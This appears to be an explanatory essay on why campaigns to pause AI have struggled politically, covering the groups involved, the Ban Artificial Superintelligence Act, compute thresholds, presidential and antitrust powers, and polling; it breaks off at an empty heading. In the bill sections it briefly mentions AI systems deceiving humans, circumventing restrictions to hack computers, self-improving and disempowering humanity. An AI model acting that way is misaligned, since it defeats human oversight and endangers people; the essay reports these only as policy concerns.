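# Why campaigns to pause AI have struggled to win political results, and what political expertise they lack

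## The demand for a pause, who makes it, and what it has achieved

A pause on AI is a government-enforced halt to developing AI systems above a stated level until stated conditions are met. The demand became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on technological risks to humanity, published an open letter against training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The pause movement consists of several groups that have since made a pause, or a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability across most intellectual tasks), their main public demand. They fear that companies will build AI that no one can control and that, at worst, it will cause human extinction. A larger set of AI safety groups wants rules against severe AI risks, but many of them do not ask anyone to stop building.

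### What a pause would stop

In October 2024, the campaign group PauseAI set out fairly exact terms for a pause. The *PauseAI Proposal* (PauseAI, 2024) would bar anyone from training a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety is guaranteed. A system would count as more powerful if it has more than a trillion (10¹²) parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training; if its training takes more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic; or if it is expected to be more capable than GPT-4. An inspector could check the first two criteria against hardware and records, but would need a forecast for the third.

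The pause would not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. An international agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency would have to approve deployments, as well as training runs above a much lower size threshold (PauseAI's example is a billion parameters). To catch secret training runs, governments could track chips, monitor energy use, inspect data centres and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few firms make the chips.

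The halt has no end date. Training could resume once developers know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control. If that proves impossible, PauseAI would never allow the training, so what it calls a pause might be permanent.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), asked for much less. It called on AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium only if the companies did not act quickly. Companies and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety protocols. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) added that it was not seeking to ban AI research as a whole or products already on the market.

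Fixed thresholds become outdated as models improve. GPT-4 was at the frontier (the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time) in 2023, but the leading models of 2026 are far more capable. Read literally, the 2024 text would now forbid training systems much weaker than those in daily use. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI give no numerical threshold in their 2026 account of the group's work, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. They ask for a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development", backed by a binding international treaty.

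A slowdown reduces the pace of development without halting it. The 2023 letter quoted one version from OpenAI, which had suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. PauseAI lists two other measures that would slow the industry: a ban on training with copyrighted material, and criminal liability for developers whose systems people use to commit crimes.

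Safety rules impose duties on companies that develop AI but don't limit the pace of development, so a company that meets its duties may train the next model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, for instance, includes requirements for transparency and for red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

In a statement dated September 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence, which does not yet exist, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". About 134,000 people have signed it, compared with 31,810 for the 2023 letter. The ban is easier to support than a pause because it takes nothing away today. It is also harder to apply, since companies could keep training more powerful models and nobody can tell in advance at what point one would become superintelligent.

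Some proposals fall between a pause and a ban. The Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a conditional treaty that would start a pause when AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test AI models, judge the risks unacceptable. The dispute then becomes about who decides when to pause, rather than whether to pause at all.

### The groups and their methods

The signatories of the 2023 letter included Elon Musk, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. They wanted the halt to be "public and verifiable" but did not explain how to verify it. The institute published policy recommendations three weeks later. The leading companies kept training models during the proposed six months.

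Joep Meindertsma put his job on hold to found PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, the group began with a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. It then demonstrated around the international AI summits, with protests in thirteen countries before the Seoul summit of May 2024. It now coordinates national groups and campaigns through legal protest and pressure from constituents on their representatives.

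The two organisations share a name and a demand, but PauseAI US has its own leadership and approach. Holly Elmore founded it after the open letter. In the Future of Life Institute's profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore recalls that there was an approach nobody was trying at the time. PauseAI US wants an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and development can proceed safely. It organises local chapters and trains volunteers to lobby members of Congress.

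The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, is far older than the campaign. For most of its history, its researchers worked on the theory of safe AI and treated persuading the public as a distraction. The institute now argues for an international treaty, and its president, Nate Soares, and co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, have written a book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a talk titled *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher argued that the treaty has to cover the whole world because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten people everywhere. He said it also has to last, because the rival plan of racing ahead of China might leave only a couple of months to solve every remaining safety problem.

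ControlAI, which started in London, campaigns to prohibit superintelligence, and much of its work is briefing lawmakers. Da Rui and Fournes class it with MIRI as a policy organisation, one that drafts proposals and takes them to politicians, while PauseAI tries to build a base of voters who care about the subject.

Stop AI wants a permanent ban and has used civil disobedience, including blockades at OpenAI's offices. PauseAI does not let its members break the law. The difference matters to both groups because outsiders confuse them. When OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in late 2025 over a threat attributed to a Stop AI activist, both groups had to issue statements condemning violence, according to *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* in the AI policy publication Transformer.

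Stop the AI Race is the newest of these campaigns. Michaël Trazzi, who had earlier spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, organised its March 2026 protest in San Francisco, where Soares and Elmore both spoke. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* paraphrases the campaign's demand as a call on chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else does too. Such a promise requires little of a company until its rivals make the same one, so it is easier to make, even for a company that doesn't mean it.

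### Schumaker's ladder

Political scientists have never been comfortable with the word "success". The sociologist William Gamson, who followed 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, applied two tests: whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. Burstein, Einwohner and Hollander (1995), in *The Success of Political Movements*, objected that these tests leave out the political process in between. They preferred a scheme that Paul Schumaker had published in 1975, which grades a government's response to a movement in five stages:

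1. Access: officials are willing to hear the movement's concerns, for example in testimony at a congressional hearing.
2. Agenda: officials put the demand up for decision, for example by introducing the desired bill in the House or Senate.
3. Policy: the government adopts the desired law.
4. Output: agencies enforce the law as the movement wished.
5. Impact: the law reduces the problem that people were protesting about.

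Burstein and his co-authors added structural change, meaning a reform of the political system that gives later campaigns a better chance. Andrews and Edwards (2004) divide the process slightly differently, starting with the agenda, then access, and ending with shifts in the long-term priorities of political institutions.

Each stage is probably harder than the one before, and may require different abilities. Disruptive protest can win a place on the agenda, and sometimes even a law, but Burstein and colleagues point out that getting the law enforced may take legal and technical expertise and the ability to monitor the enforcing agency. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010), a review of later research, found that protest has most influence at the agenda stage, and that what helps a movement to mobilise people often causes it problems once it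 has officials' attention. A movement that is good at getting an issue onto the agenda can therefore lack the abilities it needs for the later stages.

### The pause movement on the ladder

The movement has access to politicians. PauseAI US's own count is 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. Da Rui and Fournes recount that at PauseAI's conference in Brussels the same month, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position and asked for more public support. A meeting proves only that an official was willing to listen, and Bricmont's reply shows how far that can be from a decision.

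The demand for a pause is also on the political agenda, at least in the United States, where the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has brought it to Congress. Being on the agenda is a lenient test of success, since a single member can introduce a bill and most bills die without a vote.

As of December 2026 no government appears to have adopted a binding pause on frontier AI, so there is no pause law to enforce. The US government's main response to the campaign, the White House accord of September 2026, is voluntary. The binding measures that do exist are safety rules, which other AI safety groups sought by working inside government, and even these have proved fragile. President Trump rescinded the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed in October 2023, and by late 2025 the European Union was preparing to weaken and delay parts of its AI Act. The campaign has also not stopped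 companies from training one model after another beyond the limit that the signatories proposed in 2023.

It is uncertain how much credit the movement deserves for the agenda. In *Was It Worth the Effort?*, Giugni (1998) says the main difficulty in studying what movements achieve is establishing cause, because a change that protesters asked for may have happened for other reasons. There are several other possible reasons here. AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and many Americans came to resent the industry over jobs and data centres. Sanders has built a career on opposing unaccountable billionaires and might have taken up the subject without the movement's prompting.

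### Is a place on the agenda a success?

The movement to pause AI is less than four years old, which is young compared with earlier movements. Joseph Miller, who leads PauseAI UK, takes hope from the British campaign against the slave trade. Its founding committee met in 1787, Parliament prohibited the trade in 1807, and the full abolition of slavery took roughly three decades more. The pause movement's lack of a law so far is also ordinary, judging by *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy* (2024). This synthesis of studies from 68 journals over two decades concludes that most often neither public opinion nor advocacy influences policy at all.

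Whether a movement appears to have succeeded also depends on how success is measured. Johnson, Agnone and McCarthy (2006) complained that scholars had looked almost exclusively at the passage of laws, and found that the American environmental movement had influenced an earlier stage by spurring Congress to take up its issues. Movements also win things they did not ask for. The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* gives the example of the Townsend Movement of the 1930s, which wanted $200 a month for every American over sixty. It never got that, but it influenced the Social Security Act of 1935. The nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s failed to halt the arms race, but it pushed President Reagan towards arms control talks that ended in a treaty. Da Rui and Fournes allow for such a result when they argue that the voters they organise would help any serious safety policy, not only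 a pause.

The opposing case rests on the movement's own beliefs. A pensioner who receives half the money is better off than one who receives none, but if Scher is right that superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone, a measure that leaves one developer free to build it may protect nobody. A bill still awaiting a vote certainly protects nobody. Campaigners who expect superintelligence within a few years also cannot plan on having as long as the abolitionists, who could lose for twenty years and still win. Da Rui and Fournes do not claim that the agenda is enough. They begin by asking why there is still no pause, and answer that politicians face no organised voters who care about the risk.

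The disagreement therefore depends mostly on how much time remains and whether partial measures reduce the danger. Someone who expects decades of gradual progress can reasonably count the bills in Congress as a good start. But if the movement's forecasts are right, the agenda has value only if a law follows soon, and public attention may fade before then. The freeze campaign made many Americans worry about nuclear war in the early 1980s, but by the 1984 election their concern had shifted to the economy.

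## Writing a pause into law

A petition can leave questions open that a law cannot, because a judge has to be able to tell who has broken it. A law to pause AI must settle at least five:

1. Coverage: which systems may nobody build, and does the ban reach models that already exist?
2. Authority: who decides whether a system falls under the ban?
3. Detection: how would the government learn of a breach?
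4. Penalties: what happens to a company that trains a forbidden model, and to the people responsible?
5. Ending: what event lifts the pause?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have offered answers to all five. They announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. The bill has little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, but it shows how the movement's demand changes when someone has to write it as legislation.

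### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence. A system is illegal if it meets either of two definitions. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the summary Sanders and Casar released with the announcement, gives the first definition as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks. This includes any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second definition covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. A prosecutor who relied on the second definition would have to prove a capability that nobody has yet seen in use.

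The ban would also cover systems that fall short of superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine that quotes the introduced text, the bill lists six "precursor" traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of these traits, and deployment includes use inside the company that built it. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

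The temporary pause applies to "advanced" AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this means any system whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. From then on, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before releasing a model to the public.

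The department would have cabinet rank, and a board of outside experts would advise it. Its staff would monitor frontier systems from training to use. They would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The department would work with the State Department towards international agreements.

Individuals who break or evade the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies face what the sponsors call "the corporate death penalty", which the blogger Kunal Ganglani (2026) explains in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as dissolution by a court. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a substantial risk, so a manager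 who suspected that a model might develop a forbidden trait and trained it anyway could be guilty.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a milder bill a year earlier, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a federal testing programme before deployment. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter, a site that summarises legislation. A rich company might decide to pay that fine, which comes to at least $365 million a year, but it cannot treat dissolution or a prison sentence as a business expense.

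The weakest part of the Sanders-Casar bill may be how its pause ends. The pause would end once officials have filled their posts and written their rules, even if no one has solved the safety problem. PauseAI would instead keep a pause in place until developers know how to build powerful systems safely. The bill's phrase "fully staffed" gives the White House a good deal of control over how long the pause lasts. A president who dislikes the pause could appoint a small, friendly staff, issue permissive rules and declare the work complete, while one who likes it could prolong it by leaving a few posts empty.

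How easily inspectors can catch a company also depends heavily on which part of the bill it breaks. A training run above 10²⁵ operations needs thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors have physical evidence to look for. They can find deception or the ability to speed up research only by testing a finished or half-finished model, and developers may not know about such a trait until it appears.

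Sanders had earlier targeted data centres, which are easier to police because building sites of that size are hard to hide. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, a Senate bill of March 2026, would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passes a safety law. But companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have, so the moratorium would at most slow them down.

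### Would the ban cover models already on sale?

The wording in the September summary would almost certainly cover the leading models of December 2026, which match skilled people in programming, mathematics, translation and much written analysis. By any ordinary reading, that is a broad range of cognitive tasks, and the definition does not require a system to match people at everything. OpenAI released its model Astra on the day that Sanders announced the bill, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, a common term for AI with roughly human breadth. Brockman had a commercial interest in saying so, but a prosecutor could still cite the remark in court.

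The introduced bill appears to set a higher bar than the summary. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability", and Stan describes one that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Suppose a court judged a model on a hundred cognitive tasks, and it equalled people on sixty and surpassed them on the other forty. The model would be illegal under the summary's wording but legal under the wording Stan reports.

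Even then, somebody has to choose the hundred tasks and decide which humans to compare the model with. A model might write better contracts than the average adult but worse ones than a specialist lawyer. Ganglani thinks no current model comes near the definition, because the best ones still fail at tasks a competent intern can do. But a system could fail at some tasks and still meet the definition if the test is whether it outperforms humans at most of them.

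The argument over superintelligence may not matter much in practice, because the ban on precursors is far wider. Reason notes that the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to "circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of banned traits. Reason is hostile to the bill, but this criticism rests on the sponsors' words and the bill's text. Reason also cites a November 2026 estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

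If the bill covers current models, its pause would have little effect on the leading developers, because waiting for a charter would not let them develop a system that the law bans permanently. The ban on possession could also apply outside those companies, for example to a university that has downloaded a model with one of the six traits. Businesses and hospitals would lose tools that they use every day. This is hard to reconcile with Casar's enthusiasm for medical breakthroughs and assurance, reported by Roll Call, that the bill would not pause all AI.

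It would also take away the political advantage of banning something that does not yet exist. A law that removes popular products gives millions of people a reason to oppose it.

Judges might well narrow the ban. The US Constitution requires criminal laws to give fair notice of what they forbid, and courts strike down those that are too vague for an ordinary person to understand. When a criminal law is ambiguous, courts tend to prefer the reading that favours the defendant. A defence lawyer whose client faced 20 years in prison would use both doctrines against phrases such as "could lead to". Litigation would probably take years, and companies would keep training models in the meantime.

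Casar has since suggested a smaller bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. In a November interview that Reason describes, he said this "skinny bill" would be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republicans. But it would be just as hard to draft. The current bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. Companies already use AI to write code and run experiments, so a skinny bill would have to specify how much of that work a human must do.

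### How a compute threshold works

Drafters who want to avoid arguing about intelligence can regulate computing power instead. For the language models now in use, a simple formula gives a good estimate of how many operations, or steps of arithmetic, the main stage of training takes:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a word or part of a word, that the model learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. The model first processes the token to make a prediction, which takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition. The training program then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more.

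Meta's Llama models show how the sum works, because the company published the figures. The version with 70 billion parameters learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴

That is just below a line at 10²⁵. The largest version of the following release, in July 2024, had 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

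This is nearly four times the limit, so the law would have required Meta to stop.

This appeals to regulators because a company knows both numbers before it starts a run. Officials can approve or refuse the run based on the company's plan, without predicting what the model will be able to do, and then check the plan against the chips and the electricity bill.

A legal threshold of 10²⁵ operations was meant for a few giant companies. Reaching it was expensive in 2023, but many firms can now afford to. Nvidia's H100 sustains roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice, so one chip would need about 800 years to perform 10²⁵ operations, and 10,000 chips would need 29 days. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, the run would cost about $14 million, and newer chips make it cheaper.

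Developers have meanwhile learned to train models with less computing power. Researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in the field, estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that rate held for four years, the requirement would halve six times, and a model that once took 10²⁵ operations would take one sixty-fourth as many, or about 1.6 × 10²³. The same ten thousand chips could train it in about eleven hours. A company could therefore build a model as capable as the ones the drafters had in mind and remain far below the limit.

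The formula also leaves out a growing share of the work. A developer can improve a finished model by training it further on tasks a computer can mark, or by letting it reason longer before it answers. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one. Lawmakers have to specify whether the total includes operations at all these stages, and whether a company that starts from another company's model must add the operations the other company used.

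Lawmakers can help keep a compute threshold up to date by including a way to revise it. Hawley's bill sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations and, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket, lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition, which takes effect if Congress approves. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and the European Commission can change that figure without a new law. This flexibility could weaken a bill meant to pause AI development, because whoever can lower the threshold when small models become dangerous can also raise it when companies complain.

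### Can a movement keep changing its demands?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argued that a mass movement is the wrong tool for AI policy, citing as evidence that thresholds go out of date. Writing shortly before Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in 2025, Leicht thought a movement built on a pause at GPT-4's level, or on a limit of 10²⁵ operations, would already have been "basically unworkable". PauseAI's 2024 proposal contains both thresholds, and Sanders and Casar chose the 10²⁵ limit a year after Leicht's warning.

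Leicht argues that people join a movement for specific demands and judge its progress by them, so changing those demands can feel like betrayal and split the membership. But useful AI policy has to keep changing, because it depends on how developers build their models and how good Chinese models are. A small group of experts can drop last year's proposal much more easily than a mass movement can. Leicht compares the movement with the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind a single policy and could not transfer their support to another cause afterwards.

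Road safety campaigners could move from one demand to the next, from seat belts to car design to speed limits, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI safety has no comparable measure, since nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Leicht adds that an apparent victory may even do harm, for example if companies stop releasing advanced models but continue to use them internally. If the movement instead asks for "regulation" in general, politicians can satisfy it with laws that do little for safety.

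PauseAI replies that a movement needs one clear demand and that other organisations can draft the policy. Members rally around "pause", and specialists at groups such as MIRI and ControlAI work out the thresholds. On this view, the demand has never changed, and the 10²⁵ threshold is a detail that a lawyer can update without consulting the protesters.

This answer works for the numbers. Few of the people who demanded cleaner air knew how many micrograms of soot a cubic metre should contain, and they didn't need to. The answer is weaker on the choices that determine what a pause is, such as whether it covers models already on sale, and whether it ends with a safety finding or once a department is staffed. Those are political questions, and how they are settled determines who will fight the law. If the movement leaves them to others, it may end up supporting a bill that differs a lot from what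 its members want. Legislators also ask campaigners what exactly they would prohibit, and a campaigner who can't say may fail to win their support.

The movement could compromise by settling the principles and leaving only the measurements to others. For instance, it could insist that the pause last until independent scientists certify that a method of control works, and that a regulator review the threshold every six months. Those demands would still apply if developers changed how they train models. They would not fully answer Leicht's objection, because a discovery about where the danger lies could make halting large training runs the wrong aim.

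### What a president could do without a new law

Congress has already given presidents several powers over technology and industry, so a sympathetic administration would not have to wait for a new bill to act. But those laws were written for other purposes, and none clearly allows the government to stop an American company from training a model in the United States.

Export controls are the best-established legal tool. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips, software or technical knowledge abroad. This power can slow foreign developers, and it also extends to a model's weights, the parameter values needed to run a copy. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of certain unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In May 2025, just before companies had to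 comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

Export control law covers the transfer of technology to foreign countries, and to foreign nationals inside the United States, but not training done in the United States by a company's American staff. Courts have limited power to intervene because Congress exempted most export decisions from the usual review of agency action. A company can still argue that officials have exceeded their authority under the statute or violated the Constitution. In 2000, a federal appeals court held in a case about encryption software that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Developers who publish their models would probably claim the same protection.

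The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information about industrial capacity, allocate scarce materials and require companies to fill government orders before anyone else's. President Biden used the power to demand information in his 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. Requiring reports is far less than halting training, and even that requirement ended when President Trump revoked the order.

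A bolder president could try to allocate chips away from frontier training by arguing that they are needed elsewhere for national defence. But Congress passed the Act to increase production, and judges may refuse to let a president use it to prevent production. The Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress, although he said the Korean War required it. In 2022 the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides questions of vast economic importance, and whether to stop the leading AI companies would surely be such a question. Congress also has to renew most of the Act's powers periodically, and could let them lapse if it opposed using them this way.

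The government could also use its purchasing power by refusing to buy AI from any company that trains models above a given limit. President Trump has already attached conditions to AI purchases through an order called "Preventing Woke A.I. in the Federal Government", listed in BGR Group's *Federal AI Landscape Report* (2025). But a company can avoid such a condition by giving up the contract, and the largest developers have plenty of other customers. The law also requires presidents to connect purchasing rules to economy and efficiency in government buying. Courts blocked President Biden's vaccine requirement for federal contractors partly because they thought this connection was too weak.

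Model releases are harder to control because no general statute requires a company to get a federal licence before offering a new model to the public. An executive order can direct agencies, but it binds a private company only where a statute gives the president power over that company. In September 2026 Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, told Fox that the administration was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). The White House accord later that month therefore relied on the companies' consent. A delay in release would still leave companies free to train stronger models and use them internally, the outcome Leicht warned about.

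All these measures are vulnerable to the next election. A new president can revoke an executive order in a day. A formal regulation lasts somewhat longer, since an agency usually has to propose its repeal, consider public comments and give reasons that a court can examine. An act of Congress stays in force until Congress changes it, although officials who dislike it can enforce it weakly. A halt might have to last decades, so administrative action is a way to gain time while Congress debates a law. It can also set up things the law would need, such as records of who owns large numbers of chips.

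### Why companies cannot simply agree to stop

If the government will not order a pause, AI developers could in theory agree to one themselves. Several appear to have an interest in doing so, since each fears losing customers if it slows down alone. The Stop the AI Race campaign appeals to this interest by asking every chief executive to promise to pause if the others do. But antitrust law exists to prevent this kind of agreement between competitors to hold back their products.

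Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When rivals agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without asking whether it had good effects. A company can be fined $100 million or more, and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers who paid too much can sue for three times their losses. A judge might treat a pact on AI safety more leniently than a plain cartel, because companies may cooperate on testing standards and safety research. But a promise not to train a better model goes further, because it denies customers the improvement that competition would have brought.

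Good intentions are unlikely to protect an agreement among AI companies to pause from antitrust law. In the 1970s the National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978, holding that competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI companies would have to make almost the same argument to defend a pause.

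Any company may legally pause on its own. Several may even slow down at the same time if each decides independently, but a public promise that depends on what rivals do makes that independence hard to prove. Companies cannot safely promise one another to stop, but they may jointly ask Congress for a mandatory pause, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying, even for laws that reduce competition. Obeying such a law would not be a conspiracy.

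Congress could remove the antitrust obstacle with an exemption, and Saunders reported in September 2026 that it had already written the bill the companies asked for. House leaders instead scheduled a vote that week on who should pay when a data centre needs new electrical equipment. The Defense Production Act already gives companies a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved for national defence. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this provision in 2020 to coordinate pandemic medical supplies. A president would have to determine that there was a threat to national defence, and the attorney general would have to conclude that no arrangement less harmful to competition would work.

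Informal encouragement offers much less protection. David Sacks, who designed the Trump administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the companies in September 2026 to stop pretending that they needed permission to slow down. His remark does not bind a court, a state attorney general or a customer seeking damages. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to sue and federal prosecutors have five to bring charges, so a company that slowed down because of the remark could still face a case under the next president.

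## Turning public concern into organised voters

Any legal route to a pause depends on politicians choosing it. Polls show wide public support for stricter control of AI, but few politicians expect to lose an election by ignoring that support. PauseAI's main project is to change that by building a constituency of voters whom politicians can identify and expect to reward or punish them over the issue.

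### Why majority support may not move a legislator

Polls usually measure preference, which is the side a person takes on an issue. Politicians also care about salience, which is how much the issue affects how people vote. Someone can favour a pause and still choose a candidate for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suppose a district has 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 want a pause and 30,000 don't. A legislator thinking of voting for one could estimate the effect on her next election like this:

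net votes = (supporters × share who would switch to her) − (opponents × share who would desert her)

In a district of 100,000 voters, 70% might support an AI pause and 30% oppose it. If a candidate backs the pause, and 1% of supporters switch to her while 5% of opponents desert her, she gains 700 votes and loses 1,500. With this 70–30 split, she loses more votes than she gains if opponents are more than about 2.3 times as likely as supporters to change their vote over the issue.

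Gun control in the United States is a familiar example of a popular policy failing to become law. After a gunman killed 26 people at a Connecticut primary school in December 2012, about nine in ten Americans told pollsters that they wanted background checks on all gun buyers. A Senate amendment to extend the checks failed the following April with 54 votes, six short of the number it needed. The Pew Research Center found that year that about a quarter of people who put gun rights first had given money to a group active on gun policy, compared with about one in twenty of those who put gun control first. The difference in how much each side cared was not the only obstacle, though, because a majority of senators voted for the amendment and it failed under the Senate's 60-vote rule.

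The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with large stakes tend to organise better than big ones. A handful of AI companies stand to lose billions from a pause, so each has good reason to pay for lobbyists. The public is far larger, but one more letter to Congress will almost never decide the result, and everyone would get the benefits of a pause whether or not they wrote. Even a parent who fears that AI could kill her children can therefore reasonably leave the letter-writing to others.

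AI executives and investors back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections. By April 2026 it had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. By contrast, PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023.

Even unorganised opinion can influence politicians. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators worry about voters who are not yet paying attention, because a rival could stir them up before the next election. But legislators have to suspect that those voters exist. A co-founder of PauseAI's Australian chapter, commenting on the account by da Rui and Fournes, said that a politician's aide told them at a first meeting that no constituent had ever raised AI with the office. In surveys at the time, four-fifths of Australians were concerned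 about AI's negative effects.

### What the polls asked

The best-known early poll on a pause came days after the 2023 open letter. YouGov told 20,810 American adults that more than a thousand technology leaders had called for a six-month pause on certain large AI systems, and asked whether they would support one. In that poll, 69% said yes and 13% said no. Later that month, the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults its own version of the question and found 51% in favour and 25% against. The 18-point gap in support suggests that many people had no firm view and were influenced by the wording.

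Campaigners have commissioned several polls on superintelligence. In Britain, ControlAI and YouGov found in 2023 that 60% supported a global ban on AI smarter than humans, according to *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety* (2023), a campaign newsletter. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025 and found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% wanted fast development without regulation.

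In spring 2025 Gallup, which was not campaigning for a pause, asked about 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. It found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. This is good evidence that the public would tolerate a slowdown, but weaker evidence that it would tolerate a pause, because Gallup did not ask whether people would give up a product they use or let a Chinese company take the lead.

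Extinction from AI ranks low when pollsters ask people to compare it with other worries. Rethink Priorities asked people in 2023 which of five causes was most likely to wipe out humanity. Nuclear war came first with 42%, and AI came last with 4%. In the same survey, 72% worried little or not at all about AI's effects on their daily lives. Transformer reports that every demographic group in a 2025 Seismic poll ranked extinction last among its concerns about AI, below jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

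Dislike of AI in general has grown strong enough to interest politicians. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, voters' net opinion of AI was worse than their net opinion of ICE, the federal agency that carries out deportations. But a politician who wants these voters' support could promise to protect jobs or restrict data centres without mentioning a pause.

Some of these priorities may have changed in September 2026, when the risk of extinction became front-page news. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". In a London newspaper report, *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026), PauseAI UK's director Joseph Miller says the message suddenly clicked. Tens of thousands of people signed up to the campaign within days. The polls from 2023 and 2025 cannot show how many voters now share this fear, or how long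 it will last.

### PauseAI's theory of change

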